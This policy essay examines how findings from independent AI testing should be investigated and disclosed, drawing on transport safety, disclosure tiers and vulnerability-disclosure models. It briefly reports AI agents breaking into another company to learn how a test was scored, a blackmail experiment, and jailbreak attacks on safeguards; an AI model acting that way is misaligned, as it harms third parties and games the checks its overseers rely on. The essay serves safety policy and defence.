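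The closest model for investigating AI incidents is probably the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil air crash in the United States. Congress funds the board, which can inspect wreckage and demand records without permission and must publish its findings. Aircraft makers and airlines supply technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. It can't fine anyone or order a repair, so its influence depends on the quality of its reports and on public pressure.

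OpenAI, by comparison, set the dates that METR could investigate, could reject questions, and could redact what it considered confidential. A public investigator with the transport board's powers could have followed the evidence back to May and investigated why OpenAI failed to act on the alert in June. But an AI incident, unlike an air crash, is easy to hide and may be known only to the developer. A similar body for AI would therefore also need a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, as the FRONTIER Act would.

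### Gold Eagle

The United States launched another coordination body, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to help find, confirm and repair security flaws in the country's critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and suppliers of open-source software take part.

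The clearinghouse is meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software for the same flaws, and to decide which patches are most urgent. According to Inside Privacy, the White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank reports. How well it works is harder to judge. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* observed that the public could not use it and that how it operated remained unclear. Companies take part voluntarily, and by September they could also choose among state and private schemes for sharing flaws that AI had found, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

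Gold Eagle mainly deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, not with the harmful behaviour of AI systems. It might have helped to coordinate patches for the programs that OpenAI's agents exploited, but the agents' willingness to break into another company would fall outside its stated purpose, as would a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Its announced tasks also do not include investigating incidents and publishing the causes.

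### Lawsuits and leaks

A developer that lets investigators in may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fear legal and reputational damage if outsiders discover wrongdoing. They suggest agreeing in advance on publication terms and on what to do if a court demands the investigators' records. This would also save time after an incident. OpenAI and METR did not settle their terms until nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

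Transport law offers a stronger protection. American courts can't admit the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can use factual evidence that its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would give developers less reason to resist an investigation, but could make it harder for victims to win compensation. Investigators with legal powers would depend less on the developer's goodwill, but they might still need such a rule, because employees may say less in an interview if they expect their words to be repeated in court.

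The other worry is that someone could steal a list of unfixed flaws. It would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and perhaps to AI agents too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in search of information. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI not to keep reports centrally. A coordination centre can't avoid the problem so easily, because its staff need to know about a flaw until the affected developers have fixed it. They could limit the damage by storing only a general description and the names of those affected, and leaving the operational detail with the tester.

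Sending reports to many recipients creates a similar risk even without a central store. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report before the flaw is fixed. The chance of a leak is then about 5% if the report goes to five developers and about 33% if it goes to 40 organisations. It therefore makes sense to start with the developers who can fix the flaw, and to tell a wider group only after those developers have had a chance to fix it.

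## What a finding contains, and how much of it to publish

Anyone deciding how widely to share a finding needs to know how useful it is to each reader and how much an attacker could copy from it. A finding can be useful to a reader while giving an attacker little to copy. A hospital that learns a chatbot's safeguards fail half the time may cancel a purchase, but nobody could make the safeguards fail using that number alone. Premise 4, that publication helps defenders more than attackers, is easier to accept for findings like this one than for instructions for bypassing the safeguards.

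### How much a result should change a decision

The signal in a finding is how far it should shift a reader's belief, multiplied by the stakes of the reader's decision. The shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting the result if the danger is real divided by the chance of getting it if the danger is not real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do something dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A precise test comes back positive 80% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not. To update her belief after a positive result, the regulator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

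(1/9) × (80%/5%) = 16/9, which is a probability of 64%

A crude test detects just as many real dangers but gives a false alarm 40% of the time:

(1/9) × (80%/40%) = 2/9, which is a probability of 18%

If a tester reports only that a test catches 80% of dangerous models, readers still need to know how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4 may have been prone to this error, since so much pressure might also cause misbehavior in a model that would be harmless in ordinary use.

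Suppose that the danger, if real, would do $50m of damage, and that a $10m safeguard would prevent all of it. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance that the danger is real is above 20%. A positive result from the precise test would raise the regulator's estimate above that threshold, so she would require the safeguard. A positive result from the crude test would nearly double her estimate but leave it just below 20%, so she still wouldn't require it.

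Multiplying the change in belief by the $50m gives about $27m for the precise result and $4m for the crude one. This is a useful first ranking, but it doesn't show that the crude result would not change the regulator's decision. A better method is to calculate what each test is worth to her before anyone runs it. The precise test has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, in which case the safeguard saves $22m on average after its cost, so the test is worth up to $2.75m, while the crude test alone is worth nothing.

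Two crude tests might be useful together. If both came back positive and their errors were independent, her estimate would rise to 31%, which is enough to act on. If the second team reused the first team's questions, its test would probably repeat the same errors and raise her estimate much less.

A negative result can matter just as much. If the regulator had started at 30%, she would have been ready to require the safeguard. A negative result from the precise test would lower her estimate to about 8%, so she would not require it, saving the $10m.

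### Decision value and operational detail

The decision value of a finding is how useful it is to a particular reader in making a decision. Operational detail is the information that would let someone reproduce the harm. A finding can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, step-by-step instructions for defeating the safeguards of a model nobody uses any more contain plenty of operational detail, but no hospital or regulator would change its plans because of them.

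In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

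Three completions in ten attempts are very strong evidence that the model can carry out such an attack, because a model without the ability would almost never manage even one. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The institute also said the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems, and keep thorough logs. The announcement did not describe how the model got through any of the 32 steps, but a manager does not need those details to act on the advice.

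### A null result in biology

The second case is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group had completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

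How much this should reassure anyone depends on whether the trial would have detected a benefit. So few people succeeded in either group that Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success at about 36%, and a trebling at 73%. If the AI had no effect, a trial like this would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratios in favour of no effect are therefore:

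| Alternative to no effect | Chance of a null result if the alternative is true | Likelihood ratio for no effect | Belief in the alternative, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds of success | 64% | 95/64 ≈ 1.5 | 40% |
| AI trebles the odds of success | 27% | 95/27 ≈ 3.5 | 22% |

The lack of a significant difference is decent evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one. The AI group did slightly worse, which somewhat strengthens the case against a large benefit, but it did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

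Unusually, there is also a record of how far the trial moved people's beliefs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the results beforehand. The median prediction for the AI group was a 27% success rate, about five times the true figure. The virologists were further off than the people chosen for their forecasting record.

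Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1tn of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Even a change of a tenth of a percentage point matters when the possible loss is very large. If such an outbreak cost $1tn, the median forecaster's expected loss would have fallen by $1bn, about 500 times the trial's $1.9m cost. The trial changed the estimate of the risk, not the risk itself, so it has value for decisions only if someone spends money differently or changes a rule because of it.

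A future positive result would probably have a larger effect. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), recommends running such trials about twice a year, since four new frontier models came out during this trial. He also thinks recording predictions in advance made the result more useful, because otherwise many experts could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it.

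Hong and colleagues published their methods in some detail after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. The finding that beginners mostly failed gives an attacker little help. Publication would have been much harder to approve if most of them had succeeded and the paper had described what the AI told them.

### An unfixed weakness in many models

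Suppose a tester discovers that the same kind of attack defeats the safeguards on five developers' models, and nobody has fixed the weakness. A bank that uses one of the models needs to know that it can't rely on those safeguards and should add its own checks. The bank doesn't need to know how to carry out the attack, but the developers do, because they can't repair the weakness or confirm that a repair works without reproducing it.

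For the developers, then, the operational detail is most of what makes a finding useful in making decisions. The bank and almost everyone else can decide what to do without that detail, which is the main argument for sending different versions of a finding to different readers.

Even the bank's version may be awkward to publish. If the tester names the five models, attackers learn where to look, but if she doesn't, the bank can't tell whether the warning applies to it. She could tell the developers first and require them to warn their business customers privately, though a warning sent to thousands of customers will not stay private for long.

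### Who gets which part

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, has proposed a system of this kind for tests of AI's biological abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of a report among three audiences:

| Audience | What it would normally receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, who took part, which models the testers used, the main findings and the study's limits |
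| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed methods and analysis, full descriptions of the threat, and general information about how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| The developer and others responsible for preventing the harm | Specific weaknesses, training data and private sets of test questions |

The Forum would keep a specific weakness private until the developer had fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. It does not explain how this would work when several developers share the weakness. If the tester has to wait until every developer has fixed it, the slowest one can delay publication for as long as it takes. A fixed deadline avoids this, but some of the models may still be vulnerable when the weakness is published.

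Many of the Forum's categories also depend on the result. For example, it would normally name the models tested, but not if that would draw attention to an especially vulnerable one. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a tester claims that a model can't do something dangerous, since outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. This is reasonable for any single report, but over many reports the public would get much more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones.

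An international network of government AI institutes favours openness more than the Forum does. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the network advises publishing as much as possible unless there is a reason to withhold it. The Forum would share information more widely only when it is confident that doing so is safe. This difference may come partly from the subject, because the network's advice covers all kinds of AI testing and the Forum's covers only biology.

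The network asks evaluators to report at least:

- what the test is for and which uses of the model it covers
- what they measured and how
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

It would withhold dangerous test questions, attack methods that could help malicious users, and enough of the test to stop developers from training on it. Like the Forum, it distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and the developer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withheld the details of the attacks used against AI safeguards. It also withheld each system's scores for particular hazards until they could be reported with proper margins of error.

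### Executive Order 14409

The American government has gone much further towards secrecy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up its classified tests of hacking ability, as well as the voluntary 30-day reviews. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

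Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that many of the security staff who protect American power and water companies will not learn the results either. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

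Much of the secrecy is the officials' choice, because the order does not forbid them from publishing a summary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the American testing centre reportedly stopped publishing because of an instruction the administration gave days after Trump signed the order.

De Mooy would publish the conclusions but not the tests. For decades, the American government has published the technical limits above which a product needs an export licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. She wants officials to do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

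If a threshold is published, a developer can design a model to stay just below it. De Mooy recognises this problem with thresholds based on computing power, which developers can avoid by improving a model after its main training. She would use these thresholds only as a first screen. Her yearly figures are harder to object to, since they contain almost no operational detail.

The British institute's published report on Mythos Preview also covered hacking, and it concerned one of the most capable models available. The American government might have good reasons to classify a particular result, but the British report makes it hard to argue that every result on hacking has to be secret.

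### What publication is good for

Publication lets outsiders check developers' claims. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests, including the British institute's. It found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measured how well a model exploits flaws, so Epoch could confirm Anthropic's claim about that skill.

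There was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at discovering flaws. Companies with access to the model reported far more flaws than before, but they had also begun spending far more to look for them. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch's analysis therefore supported one of Anthropic's claims and left the other in doubt, which is more useful than trusting either the company or the sceptics.

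Publication also makes it easier to notice when people are discussing different versions of a model. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others had used the much stronger version released in April. The British institute's results seem contradictory unless the version is specified. It first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulated attack, and later that the April version had finished it in three of ten attempts.

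Users can draw their own conclusions from published results, although they may go too far. The British institute found that Mythos Preview kept making progress as it used more computing power. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders will therefore have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Breunig may be right, but the institute measured attacks on a simulated network with weak defences, not the cost of making real software secure.

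*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, argues that when developers keep safety research to themselves, their rivals repeat it and outside researchers have to guess which problems nobody is working on. It cites interviews in the self-driving car industry, where staff described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and companies were reluctant to share crash data. The evidence about AI companies is more mixed. One former OpenAI employee described resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks, while a current one said the company published most of it.

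### Reasons to hold back, apart from attackers

If published test questions end up in a model's training data, even an unsafe model can pass by memorising the answers, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety. The international network advises testers to withhold a large part of each test and compare a model's scores on the public and hidden questions. If a model gets 90% on the public questions and only 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably seen the public ones before. This is a good reason to withhold questions, but not scores.

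*On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility that a model could learn to misbehave by reading many accounts of AI systems misbehaving, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner suggests filtering such accounts out of the training data, which would still let people read them.

A more common worry among people concerned about AI catastrophes is that impressive results will spur competitors to move faster. Christiano (2023) gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was an adviser to ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and wanted it to publish more. He guessed that the benefits of sharing information about what AI models can do were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up development.

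He argued that the people pushing AI forward already know what their models can do, while governments and the public do not. Publication would therefore influence those who might slow AI down or make it safer more than those speeding it up. He also thought developers would take too few precautions if they underestimated their own systems, and that clear evidence of dangerous abilities would do a lot to shape government policy.

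He also thought that faster progress now would partly mean slower progress later, since companies would use up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose publication brings AI forward by one day now but gives back half a day later, when AI is much more powerful. Christiano guessed that a day at that later stage is worth about twice as much for safety work as a day now:

0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

On these numbers, the acceleration causes no net loss. But he thought the time given back could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. At zero, the world loses a full day of preparation, and at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 0.8 days. He called his overall estimate a "wild guess" and did not claim to have made a complete argument.

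Later discussion has mostly narrowed the dispute to which kinds of information should be shared. A reviewer of Christiano's post concluded from it that publishing test results and ways of getting more out of an existing model is fine, but publishing techniques for training more powerful models is bad. *On closed-door AI safety research* agrees that developers should sometimes withhold safety research that would also improve their competitors' models, but warns that a company might use this reasoning to protect a commercial advantage.

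Later events have weakened one part of Christiano's argument. He was less worried about speeding up AI agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful systems, and expected them to become about as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to game their objectives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company largely to find out how a test was scored. The rest of his case does not depend on agents being safe, and may be stronger now that developers publish many test scores themselves. An independent tester who confirms those results shows regulators that the scores can be trusted, while telling competitors little.

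Weak findings can also mislead people. The network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, a score consistent with a true rate from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may be no better, but headline writers would probably call it the winner. Reporting the uncertainty helps readers who understand it, though others may still remember only the ranking.

Testers make this problem worse if they publish only alarming results. Suppose ten teams run the precise test from the earlier example on ten harmless models. There is a 40% chance that at least one team will get a false positive. If only that team publishes, readers will see one worrying result and not know how many reassuring ones there were. A government that pays for tests could prevent this by requiring every team to register its test beforehand and report the result, whatever it is.

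Finally, developers may stop cooperating if testers publish findings that embarrass them. METR has admitted that this worry influenced some of its decisions about the Hugging Face report. The risk is real while access is voluntary, and a tester who loses access to unreleased models may find fewer dangers than one who keeps some results confidential. A legal right of access would remove most of the problem. Until testers have one, funders can at least require that, before a test begins, the tester and developer agree on what will be made public. At that point, neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

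## When disclosure helps defenders in theory

Premise 4 is that publishing findings about AI systems helps defenders more than attackers. It is easiest to doubt when both sides could use the finding, such as a weakness in the safeguards of an AI model that thousands of companies rely on. Security researchers have argued about such cases for decades, mainly over flaws in ordinary software, and a few scholars have turned the arguments into theoretical models. These models can show which facts matter when deciding whether to publish a particular finding, though they can't settle the decision.

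### Military secrets and open code

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that hiding how a system works will not make it safe. The armed forces take the opposite view, which a Second World War slogan put as "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both could be right. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton administration, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers produce four cases:

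| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Armies typically keep the location of land mines secret because an enemy who knew it could walk around them, and outsiders can teach armies little about laying mines. Code that many companies use is closer to open-source software, because attackers could find many of its flaws anyway, while outside programmers can suggest repairs. Repeating what everybody already knows changes little, so that information belongs in the public domain.

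Information sharing, where disclosure can help both defenders and attackers, is the hardest case. If the police describe a new type of fraud, banks can guard against it, but other criminals can copy it. Disclosing an unfixed weakness in several AI models usually creates the same problem.

Secrecy also works better against a first attack than against later ones. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), describes a householder who digs a pit on the path to his door and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but he can warn his friends, who will walk around it. The householder could make those warnings useless by digging new pits elsewhere between attacks. He could also hide a camera, which an intruder may never notice, even after many visits.

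Attackers can easily probe mass-market software, firewalls and encryption many times, learn from each failure and tell others what they learned. Keeping secret how these products work therefore gives little protection after the first attacks. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a comment on Swire's article, summarises this as a question of how easily an attacker can probe the system.

An attacker can also probe a public chatbot easily, by sending it thousands of requests. The developer can make this harder by banning suspicious accounts, and it can change its safeguards from time to time, which is like moving the pits. Its monitoring is more like the camera, since a user may never learn what sets off an alarm. A tester could therefore publish the finding that a safeguard fails and still have good reason to keep the monitoring rules secret.

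Swire thought advocates of open source assumed that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Publishing a password, for example, helps attackers without teaching defenders anything. He concluded that disclosure is most useful when a system has many outside users and nobody can privately warn the honest ones or order them to protect themselves, as an army can with its soldiers.

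AI products fall between these situations. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user, much as a general can order a new defence. But the developer can't make a hospital or bank add its own checks, or expect a warning sent to thousands of customers to stay private.

In the 2001 draft, Swire also expected government agencies and companies with monopoly power to keep more secret than is good for society. If he was right, the owner of a flawed system is a poor judge of how long to keep the flaw secret.

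### How long a developer should get

Someone other than the developer could instead set a deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the protected period, the time a developer gets to release a fix before the flaw becomes public. In the model, a public body sets the period to keep the total cost to society low, and the developer then decides when to release its fix. The developer typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body shortens the period to get the fix released sooner. Sometimes the developer then releases the fix on the day the period ends.

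A simple example with invented numbers gives the same result. Suppose that fixing a flaw in T days costs the developer $16m divided by T, so that a 40-day fix costs $400,000 and a slower 80-day fix costs $200,000. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost users an expected $10,000 a day. The total cost is

$16m/T + $10,000 × T

This is lowest at 40 days, when it comes to $800,000. But if the developer bears only a quarter of its users' losses, the cost it cares about is

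$16m/T + $2,500 × T

which is lowest at 80 days. Users then suffer for twice as long, and the total cost to everyone rises to $1m.

Now suppose the flaw will become public after 40 days, and that publication would raise users' losses to $50,000 a day until the fix arrives. Each day of delay after that would cost the developer $12,500 and save it less than $10,000 on the fix, so it would finish on day 40. If publication raised the losses to only $20,000 a day, each day of delay would cost the developer $5,000, and it would finish more than two weeks after the deadline.

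A deadline can also be too short. If the $50,000 figure applied and the developer had only 20 days, it would still take about 36 days, because working faster would cost it more than its share of the harm. Users would spend 16 days exposed to every attacker, and the total cost would be about $1.4m, more than with no deadline.

Arora and colleagues also considered whether a hurried developer produces a worse fix. They found that a longer protected period does not always improve the fix. If some users can protect themselves without it, the public body can set a shorter period, though this can leave the remaining users worse off.

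### When attackers may already know

A deadline matters less if attackers already know about the flaw. The following model is only an illustration, and its times are invented. Let p be the chance that attackers already know about the flaw, and h the harm they do each day once they know. Assume that publication informs every attacker and that everyone installs the fix as soon as it exists.

Under secrecy, the developer never faces publication and takes 180 days to fix the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, it gets private notice and a deadline, and takes 90 days. Full disclosure pressures the developer into fixing the flaw within 40 days, but attackers can use it until then.

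| Policy | Days until the fix | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 180 | 180ph |
| Coordinated disclosure (private notice) | 90 | 90ph |
| Full disclosure | 40 | 40h |

Full disclosure does less harm than secrecy when

40h < 180ph, or p > 40/180 ≈ 0.22

and less harm than coordinated disclosure when

40h < 90ph, or p > 40/90 ≈ 0.44

The harm per day cancels out, so a more serious flaw makes a bad choice more harmful but doesn't change which policy is best. If p is 0.3, for example, the harm is 54h under secrecy, 40h under full disclosure and 27h under coordinated disclosure, so coordinated disclosure is best and secrecy is worst.

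Coordinated disclosure beats secrecy whenever p is above zero, because it halves the time to a fix without telling attackers anything. The 0.22 threshold therefore matters only when private notice is not an option, perhaps because the developer ignores reports.

The tester usually has to guess p. If she sees attackers using the flaw, p is 1, and full disclosure does the least harm of the three. If a team of specialists needed months and privileged access to find the flaw, p may be close to zero. Data on how often people rediscover software flaws, and how fast companies fix them, can replace some of the invented numbers.

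The model also assumes that the daily harm, h, stays the same after publication, although one secretive group may do less damage than the many criminals who could use the published findings. If publication tripled the daily harm, full disclosure would cause 120h of harm, which is worse than coordinated disclosure even if it were certain that attackers already knew.

### When users are slow to install the fix

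Many users don't install fixes promptly, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Suppose half the users install the fix at once and the other half take another 60 days. If every attacker knows about the flaw when the fix is released, the delay adds 30h of harm.

Someone who prefers secrecy could have the developer release the fix without explaining what it repairs. If attackers don't work it out, the slow half is in danger only if attackers knew about the flaw beforehand. The costs become:

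| Policy | Before the fix | Among slow users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy with an unexplained fix | 180ph | 30ph | 210ph |
| Coordinated disclosure | 90ph | 30h | 90ph + 30h |
| Full disclosure | 40h | 30h | 70h |

Secrecy is now best when p is below 0.25, coordinated disclosure when p is between 0.25 and 0.44, and full disclosure when p is above 0.44. The upper threshold hasn't moved because slow users add the same harm under both kinds of disclosure.

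This version may overstate the case for secrecy, because people have less reason to hurry if nobody tells them a fix is urgent. If the slow half took 180 days to install an unexplained fix, secrecy would be best only when p was below about 0.17.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models the same problem as a game between software companies, users and a hacker. Releasing an update discloses the flaw, and users must decide whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing the update. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could easily find unknown flaws. This agrees with the simpler calculation, in which publishing is a bad idea if attackers probably don't know the flaw and are unlikely to discover it.

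A closed AI model usually has no users who are slow to install a fix, so the earlier table applies. Some copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix, which could leave the people who rely on them in danger indefinitely.

### What decides who benefits

The calculation takes p, h and the time to a fix as given. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined what determines such quantities. Scholars of international relations use "offence-defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending, for instance after the invention of the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to knowledge, asking whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more.

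Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their reasoning from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it applied to AI.

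Shevlane and Dafoe begin with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. This is close to p in the calculation. They reject a reason researchers often give for publishing, which is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should instead ask which rule she would want the whole field to follow.

For disclosure to help attackers, they must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything they need, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Ready-made code extends this zone to people with very little skill. Withholding operational detail therefore keeps many unskilled attackers from exploiting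 a flaw, but an expert may need only a hint.

Publication helps defenders if it brings in more people to work on a solution. It helps less if defenders already knew about the danger. They can benefit from a warning about one of many hidden weaknesses, but they learn nothing new from being warned about the single obvious way to misuse a technology.

Disclosure also helps defenders only if a solution exists. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks. But instructions for enriching uranium would not have helped anyone in the 1960s build a better bunker, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. In such cases, adding more defenders may achieve little.

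Finally, the solution has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor by changing the site's code. A flaw in physical locks that a researcher published in 2003 was much harder to repair. Many offices and hotels have a master key that opens every door, and he explained how to work out its shape from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publication was normal in computer security, the researcher's field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

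For software, most of these points favor disclosure. New flaws are common enough that attackers will probably find some of them without help, fixes are often quick and complete, and many devices install them automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the developer has had time to prepare a fix.

### Why AI might be different

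They expected the case for disclosure to be weaker for AI because people can use AI to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The call exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update.

Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid it. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, and the detector needed many new examples to catch up. Even a good detector of artificial voices might require companies to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

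Shevlane and Dafoe also thought that defenders might need publication less than attackers do. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, who could probably discover an important idea themselves, while many of the people who would misuse it could not.

From this they tentatively argued, in an analysis they called preliminary, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. They did not count attacks or compare fields in which researchers publish with fields in which they don't, so their conclusion is an informed expectation. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of AI laboratories.

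Shevlane and Dafoe studied research that people could turn into tools for attack, which is only part of what independent testers produce. A paper on cloning voices gives criminals a new tool that they could use against anyone with a telephone, while a test showing that a bank's login accepts cloned voices identifies one system that the bank can change. Shevlane and Dafoe note in an appendix that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, its makers can fix the technology itself. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is one such defect.

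Their argument is therefore strongest against publishing a method of misuse for which nobody has a practical defence, and much weaker against reporting that a particular product fails.

### The costs of keeping quiet

Advocates of openness can accept that secrecy sometimes works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding how a well-protected system works can make it harder to attack. The objection is to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because nobody knows how to build a perfect system and a hidden flaw can give the system's owner false confidence.

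One danger is that attackers will find the flaw while it stays secret. The earlier calculation kept p constant, but it is likely to rise with time. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 0.3 after 90 days and 0.5 after 180. Its average is then 0.2 under coordinated disclosure and 0.3 under secrecy, ignoring slow users:

Coordinated disclosure: 90 × 0.2h = 18h

Secrecy: 180 × 0.3h = 54h

Secrecy is now three times as harmful as coordinated disclosure, up from twice. It is also worse than full disclosure, which causes 40h of harm, even though p began well below the 0.22 threshold. How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly attackers rediscover flaws. If they hardly ever do, keeping a flaw secret for a few extra weeks does little harm.

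Secrecy also removes some of the pressure on developers to fix their products. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2004 that software companies used to deny flaws and not bother to fix them, while customers bought the products believing they were secure. On this view, publication also encourages developers to design the next product more carefully, a benefit that the calculation omits.

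This is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one for publishing immediately, because private notice with a firm deadline also puts pressure on the developer. But if nobody knows how to repair a model's behaviour, pressure can't produce a repair, though it might lead the developer to withdraw the feature or restrict access to it.

People outside the developer may also be able to protect themselves if warned. A hospital can switch off a chatbot, and another developer can check whether its own model has the same flaw. If warned users prevent half of the harm, full disclosure causes 20h of harm instead of 40h, and is better than coordinated disclosure when p exceeds 0.22 instead of 0.44. But an early warning without the operational detail could provide much of this benefit.

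Park and Park instead consider who looks for flaws. In their model, honest and malicious hackers of similar skill choose which systems to examine, and examining a closed system takes money or effort that examining an open one does not. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw because they can exploit or sell it, so they are more willing to spend the money or effort to examine a closed system.

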